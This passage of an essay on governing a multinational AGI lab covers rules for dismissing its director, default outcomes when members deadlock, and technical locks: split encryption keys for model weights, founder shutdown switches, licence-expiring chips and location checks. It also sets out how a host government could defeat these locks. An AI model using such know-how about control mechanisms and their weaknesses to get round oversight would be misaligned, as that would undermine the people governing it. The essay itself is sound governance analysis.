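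The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The old board had also acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Right or wrong, it could not enforce its decision, because the staff and the largest investor could take the company's work elsewhere.

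A joint lab's legal power to dismiss its director works only if the lab can keep running without that person, so staff should have contracts with the lab, and the lab should rent its compute in its own name. If the lab had a legal monopoly, its employees would have fewer places to go, though they could still refuse to work.

Contracting out the project, as in "Intelsat for AGI", would bring the problem back, because the council could not dismiss the contractor's chief executive. The contract should let the council require the contractor to replace the project's head, and let project staff become lab employees if the contract ends.

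### Rules for removing a director

Listing the grounds for removal would answer the tribunal's complaint about vagueness. They could include hiding test results, ignoring a pause, taking instructions from a government, giving anyone unauthorised access to model weights, and lasting incapacity. ITER found that a director might need to go for reasons other than misconduct, so the list should also cover failure to carry out recommendations the council has adopted. A panel of three people from outside the lab, chosen by the council before any dispute arose, could hear the case within 30 days.

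Each member should have one vote in the final decision to dismiss the director, because if votes were weighted by financial contribution, the United States could at first dismiss the director of Intelsat for AGI on its own. If the charter required six of the nine founders to agree, even the Five Eyes countries voting together could not remove the director.

A large funder could still threaten to withhold its money, as Bustani said the United States had done. The charter could suspend the vote of any member that stops paying during a removal dispute. CERN's limit of two years' unpaid dues would take effect far too late.

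Copying CERN's rules could also cause a problem when a council wants to remove its director, because CERN's director-general is the council's secretary, sends out the notices for its meetings and attends even its closed sessions. At an AI lab, the council's chair should call any removal meeting. The director would speak in their own defence and then leave the room. The ballot should be secret, as CERN's is for appointments.

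### The handover

The council should approve a short list of acting successors every year. When Bigot died in May 2022, Eisuke Tada served as ITER's interim head until the new director took over in October, according to ANS's *Fusion veteran Barabaschi selected as ITER director general* (2022). In 2020, by contrast, the World Trade Organization's director-general left before his term ended. Members could not agree which of four deputies should act as head, partly because Washington insisted on the American one, and the job stayed vacant for six months.

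An acting director should be able to continue or pause approved work, but not to start a larger training run, release weights or lift a pause that the previous director ordered. These limits would give members who want a new model a reason to agree quickly on a permanent director.

The lab must keep access to its systems when the director changes. If only the director could approve changes to the weights' storage, for example, a dismissed director could lock everyone out or refuse to hand over a password. At least two other people should always have working access, and the security team should cancel the outgoing director's access as soon as the decision takes effect. A change of director should not in itself interrupt an approved training run.

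### A director who reports danger

A director may need to give the members unwelcome news, such as that a model they have promised their voters is unsafe. The charter should make it unlawful to dismiss a director for ordering a pause, warning the safety authority or informing every member government of a danger. If the council tried to remove a director within six months of such a warning, the panel would first have to decide whether the warning was the real reason.

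A director who expected to be dismissed for incompetence could abuse this protection by issuing a warning to gain time. The panel should therefore judge only whether the director had reasonable grounds for the warning and whether the case for removal would stand without it. The warning would go to the safety authority, which could test the model while the panel considered the removal.

The tribunal's argument for protecting directors from removal is strong for an inspection body, whose head has to accuse powerful states of breaking a treaty. The director of an AI lab, who controls something states might want to misuse, needs to be able to resist them at least as much. But a lab director who goes wrong could copy the model weights in an afternoon, whereas a chemical weapons inspector could do only limited harm in a month.

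Separating suspension from removal would ease this conflict. Five of the nine members could suspend the director for up to 30 days, and the acting successor would take over at once. Removal would still need six votes and a hearing. If the removal vote failed, the director would return, and the members could not suspend them again on the same grounds. The Five Eyes could suspend a director alone, but the limits on the acting director would stop them from using those 30 days to push through a release.

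If the members lost trust in a director who had done nothing wrong, these rules would make them wait for the term to end. If they lost trust at a random point, the wait would average two and a half years with a five-year term and a year and a half with a three-year one, which is a good reason to prefer three. A ban on renewal would protect the director's independence, as it would the safety experts', but the lab would lose good directors just as they had learned the job.

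The founders could also let eight of the nine members end the director's appointment without giving reasons, provided the contract required them to pay the director's salary for the rest of the term. Any two members could still block the dismissal. A tribunal might object that this amounts to dismissal at will, although a power that needs almost every government's consent is much more limited than the unfettered discretion that the judges condemned in Bustani's case.

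## What happens when the members cannot agree?

When a council cannot agree on a director, a budget or a release, a default outcome takes effect. Funding continues or runs out, and a training run finishes or stops. The default determines which members gain by refusing to vote.

### How a bad default helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled votes on local budgets such as those of American schools. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes one budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level set by law. Voters accept any budget they like at least as much as that level, so the worse the level is for them, the more the official can ask for.

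Suppose the deciding member of a lab's council would ideally spend €10 billion and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that figure, in either direction. If rejection would leave the lab with €8 billion, this member will accept up to €12 billion, because both are €2 billion away from the ideal. For an ideal budget m and a lower default d,

Largest budget that can pass = 2m − d

| Budget if the members reject the proposal | Largest budget that can pass |
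|---|---|
| €0 | €20 billion |
| €4 billion | €16 billion |
| €8 billion | €12 billion |
| €10 billion | €10 billion |

Under a "no vote, no money" rule, the director can obtain up to twice what the deciding member wants. Romer and Rosenthal note that, paradoxically, most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them. A higher voting threshold also limits the director, because a more reluctant member then decides. In a council of nine that needs seven votes, the deciding member is the third most reluctant. If that member wants to spend €7 billion, the director can get at most €14 billion, even if a failed vote means no money.

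Oregon provided a test when it changed the default for school budgets in 1987. Before then, a school district that lost a budget vote often fell back to very little money or none, partly because the legal default depended on what the district had spent in 1916. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

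The model assumes a single vote and a single proposer. Council members can vote again the next week and write their own proposals, so a director's threats would be less effective. The threats would still work just before a deadline, such as the expiry of a chip supplier's offer.

### When training continues or stops by default

A training run continues until somebody orders otherwise, so the members who most want the model can get their way by delaying a decision. They can ask for another study, or perhaps stay away so that the council lacks a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Intelsat's committee had a quorum only if members with 8.5% of the votes attended besides the largest member, so the other members could together block any decision by not attending. If permission to train lapses unless the council renews it, the most cautious members can use the same tactics to stop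 the run.

Suppose one member gains 6 from finishing a training run and another loses 4. If the run continues by default, it finishes and the cautious member gets no compensation. If it stops by default, the keen member can offer the cautious one something worth between 4 and 6, perhaps a share of a new data centre, to let it finish. The run finishes either way, and the default affects only whether the keen member compensates the cautious one. But this assumes they have time to bargain. If the talks take three months and the run has six weeks left, the default determines whether the model gets built.

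The same applies to renegotiating the charter. Intelsat's interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent arrangements but stayed in force until they were ready in February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim rules to last as long as possible.

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would also start with interim rules. If those rules stayed in force when talks on permanent ones failed, the United States would have little reason to finish the talks. If they lapsed instead, the smaller members could threaten to let the lab lose its legal basis just after it had built AGI. The charter could avoid both problems by keeping the interim rules in force but cutting the largest member's vote share for each year the talks overran.

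### The joint-decision trap

Some defaults are bad for the group but suit each government well enough that nobody changes them. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) asked why the European Community neither progressed much nor fell apart. As in West German federalism, member governments took part directly in central decisions, and in practice they all had to agree. Each government could therefore bargain for its own interests and block any change that would leave it worse off.

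Scharpf's main example is the Common Agricultural Policy. Europeans paid for it through food prices far above world levels and through taxes spent on buying and storing the surplus. Once such a policy exists, it continues until everyone agrees to replace it, so any government that benefits can preserve it. The others put up with this because they would lose the common market if they left the Community and their vetoes if they gave it more power. Scharpf thinks governments can avoid the trap if they treat a decision as a shared problem instead of a deal to win, but he found that bargaining had prevailed in both systems.

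Reform runs into the same obstacle, because the governments have to agree to it. *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 2005) describes how a commission that Germany created in 2003 to change its constitution failed to reach agreement. Germany passed a partial reform in 2006, after its two largest parties had formed a government together. A similar coalition had created much of the joint decision-making in 1969. Escaping the trap is therefore possible, but it seems to take unusual political conditions.

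One member could block updates to an AI lab's safety rules. Suppose the members agree unanimously in 2028 on a list of dangerous abilities to test for. By 2031 the list would be out of date, but a member whose companies sold products with one of the missing abilities could refuse to add it. An expiry date would force a new decision, but the director could then threaten the members with having no safety rules. A better default would keep the old list in force and let the safety authority add to it until the council voted on a replacement.

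### Ways out of a deadlock

Lowering the voting threshold over time limits how much a member can demand for its vote. Suppose a release is worth €500 million to the other members and each day of delay costs them €2 million. A member that can block the release forever could demand nearly €500 million. If it loses that power after 60 days, the others will pay it at most €120 million, the cost of waiting 60 days.

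Intelsat's voting rule worked this way. Approval required 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, falling to 8.5% after 60 days. The treaty text from the UK Foreign Office limited the drop to a few kinds of decision, and only for work up to the first global system. Later improvements always needed 12.5%. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. The time limit may have encouraged that, or members may have disagreed little. The weakness of a falling threshold is that a majority can refuse to compromise and wait for it to drop. Sixty days was short for a satellite system that took years to build, but an AI developer can release several models in that time.

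A deadlock over the budget has a simpler remedy, which is to carry the old budget forward. If the EU starts a year without a budget, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. The European Parliament rejected the 1980 budget in December 1979, and the European Community ran on monthly twelfths until July 1980. This works less well over several years. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 states decide by consensus, last agreed on a full annual budget in 2021. For years afterwards, it ran on monthly sums based on that budget while prices rose.

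No Intelsat member had to contribute beyond its share of the original $200 million estimate. If some declined to pay extra, others could take over their portion and gain votes accordingly. In an AI lab, the richest member could use such a rule to increase its control each time the others ran short of money. To prevent this, the charter could treat the extra payments as loans that carry no votes.

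Officials who cannot agree can also refer a question to a higher body. The EU (2026) reported to the WTO that in June 2026 a committee of member states reached no opinion on draft permits for two genetically modified soybeans and one maize, so the drafts went to an appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no opinion, the European Commission may decide alone, which prevents a final deadlock.

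Heads of government have nobody above them to break a tie, but they can trade concessions on unrelated subjects. In December 2003, ITER's six partners split evenly over where to build the reactor. China and Russia supported the EU's site at Cadarache in France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's at Rokkasho. The deadlock lasted 18 months. In that time the EU threatened to go ahead without Japan, and President Chirac discussed the project with Japan's prime minister. In May 2005 the EU and Japan agreed on what the host and the losing bidder would each receive, and in June the partners chose Cadarache.

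Besides the director's post and the other concessions on jobs and contracts, Japan gained a fusion research programme at home, to which the EU side promised about €340 million. Agreeing on the loser's compensation before naming the loser probably made the result easier to accept. But side payments reward members for holding out. An AI lab should at least offer money or research sites rather than senior posts, so that it can still choose its own director.

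Another approach, "consensus minus one", ignores the objection of the state whose conduct is at issue. The OSCE's predecessor adopted this rule in January 1992 for gross violations of its commitments, and used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. The rule fails if the offender has even one ally, as Russia had in Belarus after invading Ukraine in 2022. It would add nothing where seven of nine votes are enough, but it could help with decisions that require unanimity.

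Arbitrators are best at questions that can be answered from the charter or the accounts, such as whether a member has paid its dues or whether a decision counts as major. In disputes over money, the charter could require them to choose one side's figure unchanged, which discourages extreme claims. Arbitrators have no better basis than the council for deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Founders also need to arrange arbitration early. Intelsat's members signed their arbitration agreement in June 1965, but it took effect only in November 1966 (UK Parliament, *Agreement on Arbitration*, 1965), when the organisation was more than two years old.

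Joint companies often settle a deadlock by having one partner buy out the other. Under a "shoot-out" clause, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This encourages a fair offer only if both can afford to buy. If half a lab is worth €50 billion and the poorer partner can raise only €20 billion, the richer one can offer €21 billion and the poorer one has to sell. The United States could do this to almost any other member of Intelsat for AGI.

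An option to sell at an independent valuation is fairer. Siemens owned 34% of Areva NP, a reactor builder run by the French state-controlled group Areva, and used its option to sell in January 2009. An independent expert valued the stake at about €1.6 billion. The business stayed open, but the sale did not go through until 2011. Within weeks of giving notice, Siemens had agreed to work with a rival, Russia's Rosatom, and arbitrators later ordered it to pay Areva €648 million for breaching its contract. For an AI lab, a buy-out would have to follow the same strict terms as any other departure.

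### The WTO's empty appeals court

A procedure for settling disputes can itself become deadlocked. The World Trade Organization's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* prevents obstruction at almost every step. When a government asks for a panel to hear its complaint, the WTO sets one up unless all the members agree not to. If the two sides cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. The panel's ruling takes effect within 60 days unless someone appeals or all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it.

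Appeals go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven judges serving four-year terms, three of whom hear each case. WTO members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, but appointments need consensus, and the United States has refused to agree, which has kept the body from taking new cases since December 2019. By December 2020 it had no judges left, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, published by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

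A losing government can still appeal. The ruling cannot take effect until the appeal is over, and the appeal never ends because there are no judges to hear it. One government's power over appointments has therefore undermined the rules that protected winning governments from obstruction.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked the WTO on behalf of 132 members, about four fifths of the total, to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The group had made the same proposal 101 times before, and the United States again refused. It argued that the judges had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and that the body should not resume full operation while members were discussing reform. Governments could hardly ever block an individual ruling, so refusing appointments was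 probably the most effective way for a government to protest rulings it disliked.

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals, but only in disputes among themselves. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March, including China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. The arrangement has produced results, starting with a largely successful EU case in 2022 against Colombian duties on frozen fries. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the WTO's Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and think that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals.

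*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recommended giving the WTO's search for consensus a "visible shadow of a vote", so that governments would block decisions only to defend important interests. A joint lab could apply this by holding a vote on any appointment that stays blocked for 60 days. Its charter should also name the first arbitrators and let an outsider, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, fill seats that the council leaves empty. Members who dislike the arbitrators' rulings need an alternative to blocking appointments, so the charter could let a large majority of the council overturn a single ruling.

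### A default for each decision

No single default suits all of a lab's decisions. The table gives one possible schedule.

| Decision | If the members cannot agree | Who gains from the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Last year's budget continues month by month, rising with prices, with no money for larger training runs | Members who want a smaller lab |
| Safety and security work | It continues, using a reserve that members have already paid | Nobody |
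| Training under way | It continues up to the limits the council approved, then stops | Keen members until the limit, cautious members after it |
| Release | Existing access continues, but no new release takes place | Members who oppose release |

If members cannot agree on a new budget, carrying the old one forward prevents the director or a large funder from using the threat of closure to win concessions. The strongest objection is that a lab with a flat budget would fall behind its rivals. If rivals doubled their spending every year, a lab that started level with them would be spending a quarter as much after two years of deadlock. Cautious members could therefore weaken the lab by blocking budget increases, without ever winning a vote. To limit this, willing members could pay for a larger training run themselves, without gaining votes, once the council had approved it on safety grounds.

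Safety and security work should continue during a deadlock. If testing and the protection of model weights stopped, the members least worried about an accident could use the danger to pressure the rest. A legal duty to keep working is not enough if staff go unpaid. During the American government shutdown of autumn 2025, air traffic controllers had to work without pay, and staff shortages became so bad that the aviation regulator ordered airlines to cut flights. A joint lab should therefore hold several months' pay and computing costs in reserve. The main objection is that members could label other work as "safety", since research on a model's dangerous abilities can also make it more capable. The safety authority, not the director, should therefore decide what qualifies, and these teams should get no more compute than they used before the deadlock.

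If members disagree while a training run is under way, the default is to let it continue within the limits the council set before it started, when members had less at stake. This prevents one government from demanding concessions in return for letting a half-finished model be completed. Because the run stops at those limits, members who want more training cannot extend it by stalling. However, a danger may appear only during training, and the default then favours the members who want to continue. Pause votes and the safety authority's veto would cover the clearest cases. If five of nine members are needed to extend a pause, the default would mainly decide cases in which the experts had not objected and no more than four members wanted to stop. It could still be wrong in those cases, particularly if the experts had missed something.

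**Release.** Waiting is the safer default because nobody can undo a release of weights. The strongest objection is that member governments may already be using the model internally, and any that benefit from exclusive access have a reason to block its release. The votes needed to approve access that the lab can later withdraw could fall from seven to five after 30 days, while releasing weights would always need seven. The charter could also suspend the members' own use of the model during a deadlock, except for testing and defence against attacks, so that no member benefits from delay. Governments would probably resist that rule, because early access is one of their main reasons for joining.

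## Can technical locks make the members' decisions stick?

A government that loses a vote can ignore the result if it controls the machines. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", half the data centres would be on American soil. If the other founders voted to keep a model switched off, American police could still enter the buildings where staff are able to switch it on. The other founders could complain under the host agreement, but resolving the complaint might take years.

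MacAskill's plan therefore adds two technical locks, which Forethought presents as a guard against the United States seizing the data centres once they have produced AGI. The lab would encrypt the model weights so that it could decrypt them only if two thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### Splitting a key

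The standard way to build a lock that needs several people comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which uses arithmetic instead of padlocks. In its opening puzzle, eleven scientists want any six of them, but no five, to be able to open a cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Suppose three states want to share the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They do every sum modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A trusted device picks a random number, here 3, and uses it to draw a line that starts at the secret:

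y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

State 1 receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. At x = 2 the line gives 13, so State 2 receives 2. At x = 3 it gives 16, so State 3 receives 5. The device then erases the line.

Any two states can redraw the line. From State 1's share to State 2's, the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going one step back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. States 2 and 3 also find a change of 3, and going two steps back from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. States 1 and 3 are two steps apart, with a total change of −5, or 6 modulo 11. That makes 3 per step, so they also get 7.

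One state alone learns nothing about the secret. State 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 4, the random number would have been 6, and if the secret were 0, it would have been 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, so all remain equally likely.

To require more states, the device uses a curve with more terms. For a secret s that any k of n states can recover,

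q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo p)

where the a's are random and p is a prime number larger than both s and n. Two thirds of nine founders is six, so the device would choose five random numbers and give the founders the values q(1) to q(9). Any six shares fix the curve. Five leave every possible secret equally likely.

The lab could encrypt the weights once and split the key among the founders, so that each held a share that was useless on its own. The weights can fill many disks, but the key is a number short enough to fit on a smartcard. Splitting it partly answers a reader of Forethought's Intelsat study, who doubted that a project with many governments could stop the technology from spreading.

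### Matching the lock to the charter

The lock requires any six of the nine founders to agree, but a major decision also needs two thirds of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. On its own, the lock would let six other founders decrypt a model over American objections.

Shamir notes that a more important member can hold several shares. If the United States held four shares, the other eight members held one each, and decryption required nine of the 12, the lock would match the charter. The United States and any five others could decrypt, but the other eight would be one share short.

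Washington would probably insist on that version, but it would fail in the situation MacAskill fears. If the United States seized the data centres, the other eight members could never decrypt their own stored copy. They could if each member held one share and the lab kept an encrypted copy outside the United States. The smaller founders should therefore prefer the simpler lock.

Founders can also lose shares. Suppose each has a 5% chance of losing its share in a given year. Under a six-of-nine lock, the weights become unrecoverable if founders lose four or more shares, and the chance of that is about 0.06%. If the lock required all nine shares, the chance of the weights becoming unrecoverable would be 37%. Shamir suggests requiring a bare majority, here five of nine, which survives the loss of any four shares and the theft of any four. A six-of-nine lock tolerates only three losses but five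 thefts.

If a founder leaves, the lab can cut it off by giving the remaining founders new shares of the same key, because old and new shares do not combine. It makes the new shares by drawing a new curve that starts at the same secret. The remaining founders would also have to destroy their old shares, because those would still work with the departed founder's.

### Keys that people already share

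Since 2010, the internet has used a master key that several people must activate together. Computers use it to check that entries are genuine in the root zone, the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, which manages the root zone, requires three of seven officers to activate the key, none of whom is affiliated with the organisations that run the system. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares.

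The holders of these recovery shares must prove every year that they still have them. The operator must also have written procedures for what to do if between two and four shares are lost, and if more are lost. In April 2020, when the pandemic was restricting travel, IANA changed the policy to let staff prepare signatures further ahead in an emergency. An AI lab would need similar arrangements, because a war or an epidemic could otherwise lock it out of its own models.

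The ceremonies in which officers use the key are public. IANA invited people to watch one in Virginia in November 2025, in person or by live broadcast (*Root KSK Ceremony 59*). This publicity makes it hard to use the key secretly. The ceremonies are good evidence that a shared key can work routinely for years, but they have not had to withstand a hostile host, and no government has much to gain from seizing this key.

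Nuclear weapons are a closer match in that respect. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a "dual key" arrangement. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike.

Elsewhere in Europe, American control was weaker than it looked. In 1960 visiting members of Congress found only one American sentry guarding nuclear-armed aircraft that an ally's pilots were ready to fly. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962. Britain had no second key for the American cruise missiles that arrived in 1983, partly because it would have had to buy the missiles to get one. It relied on an understanding that the two governments would decide together whether to use them.

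A smaller founder of an AI lab would face a similar choice between paying for a key and trusting a promise. Its key would protect it less than a key to a missile would, because an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied.

### A switch for every founder

The split key requires six founders to agree to decryption. But if each leadership can use the shut-down switches without the others, any one founder could force a pause, whatever threshold the charter sets. The prime minister of New Zealand, for example, could turn off every data centre.

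In the earlier example of nine members judging independently, a one-vote rule would have kept the lab idle for nearly all year. Governments would probably use a shutdown switch more sparingly than a vote, since using one would antagonise eight partners, but one founder could still threaten to use it over a trade dispute. The plan also does not specify who could turn the machines back on. If the host could do so alone, it could end any shutdown, but if all nine members had to agree, one founder could close the lab permanently.

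MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. If the fractions matched the founders' shares of investment, the eight smaller founders would own an average of slightly under 3% each, and destroying that share would register a protest without pausing the lab's work. The better remedy is to split the switch as well, so that shutting down takes as many founders as the charter requires for a pause.

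### Chips that stop without permission

A switch also has to reach the machines. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places without an internet connection. He proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it out.
2. Whoever authorises the chip signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
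3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

Each chip would contain thousands of these circuits, all guarding different functions. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a study of how to govern AI agents, points out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real authority. The founders of a joint lab would therefore want to share that key. If seven of nine founders had to sign each licence, any three could pause the lab by refusing. A second kind of licence could need only five signatures but work only after the chips had been idle for 14 days. Work would then resume after 14 days unless five founders refused to sign, as in the earlier proposal for pauses that expire.

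Each government would probably have a computer sign automatically every few days until its leaders told it to stop, so an undecided government would in effect vote to continue.

The same method could control changes to the rules on the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic version in which a new set of rules needs every major state's signature and expires after, for example, three months. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so no single state can threaten to let every chip lock by withholding its signature. If the rules still expire, the chips could fall back on a minimum set of permitted uses. A joint lab could include its protective services, such as defending hospital networks, in that set.

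### What exists today

Petrie's off-switch is only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 chip and data-centre controls by how close they are to use, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the furthest from use. The table compares controls that a joint lab might want.

| What the members decide | Possible lock | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
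| Who can decrypt stored weights | A key split among the founders | In use for other keys |
| Where the chips may be | Location checks | Built; customers choose whether to use them |
| Who may test a model | Owner and tester both approve each computation | Tested on a small scale |
| How large a training run may be | Chips that count their own operations | Counters exist, but a secure version needs research |
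| When the lab must pause | Licences that expire | Proposed |
| What a model may be used for | No reliable lock | Hard to define in a form that chips can check |

Nvidia provides the location checks through monitoring software that can show where its chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried joint approval with help from the non-profit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the institute kept its biology questions secret, Anthropic kept its model weights secret, and either could refuse any computation. The test ran on an isolated part of a computer and took under two hours.

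Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, which would then take another four years to spread widely. A joint lab could avoid most of the second delay, because it would need the chips only in its own data centres. The members would need wide deployment only to police a ban on training elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a purely American project have a team develop such technology, so that the United States could later verify an international agreement.

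American politics has moved towards tracking chips rather than sharing control of them. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would require a way to check the location of exported chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for a "kill switch". Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

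Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the US government alone issued these licences, it could stop a joint lab's chips in allied countries too.

The other founders would also have to trust whoever built the locks, probably an American company. "International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees" suggests that rival groups of states could each make a security processor, and the chip would work only when both agreed. Inspectors could also examine one in every 1,000 finished devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

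### What a lock cannot do

A model must be decrypted to run, so the split key protects models in storage, such as one the council has refused to deploy, much better than models in daily use. The founders could hardly hold a ceremony each time a machine restarted, so one approval would have to cover weeks of use. During that time, enforcement of the council's vote would depend on the people and machines at the site.

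Researchers are working on ways to run a model without anyone holding all of it. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant processes only its own part of the model and passes the results on. If a joint lab placed the parts in different countries, the host could not run the model alone. But any country holding the only copy of a part could stop the model, and producing each answer would require sending data across borders.

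One rival plan would give up this kind of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses sending full weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, if security were good enough. No ally could lose access because of a decision in Washington. But the members could not take the weights back, so a later vote to pause the model would work only if every government obeyed.

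The host state controls the buildings, the electricity and the staff's right to enter. Locks may delay a determined government, but they cannot end its control of the site. They also protect only the copies they are applied to. A founder might have a similar model from a national project or a copy made before the lock, and its engineers would take home what they had learned.

Technical locks cannot decide how a charter applies to a particular case. Chips could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but whether a computation causes harm often depends on how someone uses the result. If a council banned offensive cyberattacks, people would still have to judge whether a member had carried one out.

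### Slow and visible

The best argument for locks is that they can be useful even if a government could break them. Ansari argues that they should provide evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals and cameras do for nuclear material. A government that had to break seals, dismiss foreign staff and replace chips would need time, and its partners would notice.

The delay that locks cause can change whether breaking away is worthwhile. "International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees" models two rival blocs that can keep an agreement or race for dominance. Suppose a government values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and counts losing or a catastrophe as zero. If breaking away first gave it a 75% chance of winning, and there were no risk of catastrophe, breaking away would be worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying. It would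 therefore break away unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 11%. If locks slowed it enough to cut its chance of winning to 60%, breaking away would be worth only 0.9, even with no risk of catastrophe. Allies in a joint lab may value dominance over each other less than rivals do, which would make staying even more attractive.

This works only if the other founders can respond in time. Refusing to sell the host new chips would not affect the chips it already had. The other founders could act faster by shutting down the half of the data centres outside the United States and recalling their staff. The charter should authorise these responses in advance, so that the founders do not spend the first weeks arguing about them.

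Locks can also hold back the members who comply with them. If one member escaped the locks, the others would still need licences and signatures to run their own machines, which would lengthen the escaped member's lead. The charter should therefore let the remaining founders unlock their own chips and decrypt their stored copy once they agree that a member has broken the locks. The accused member should have no vote on that question.
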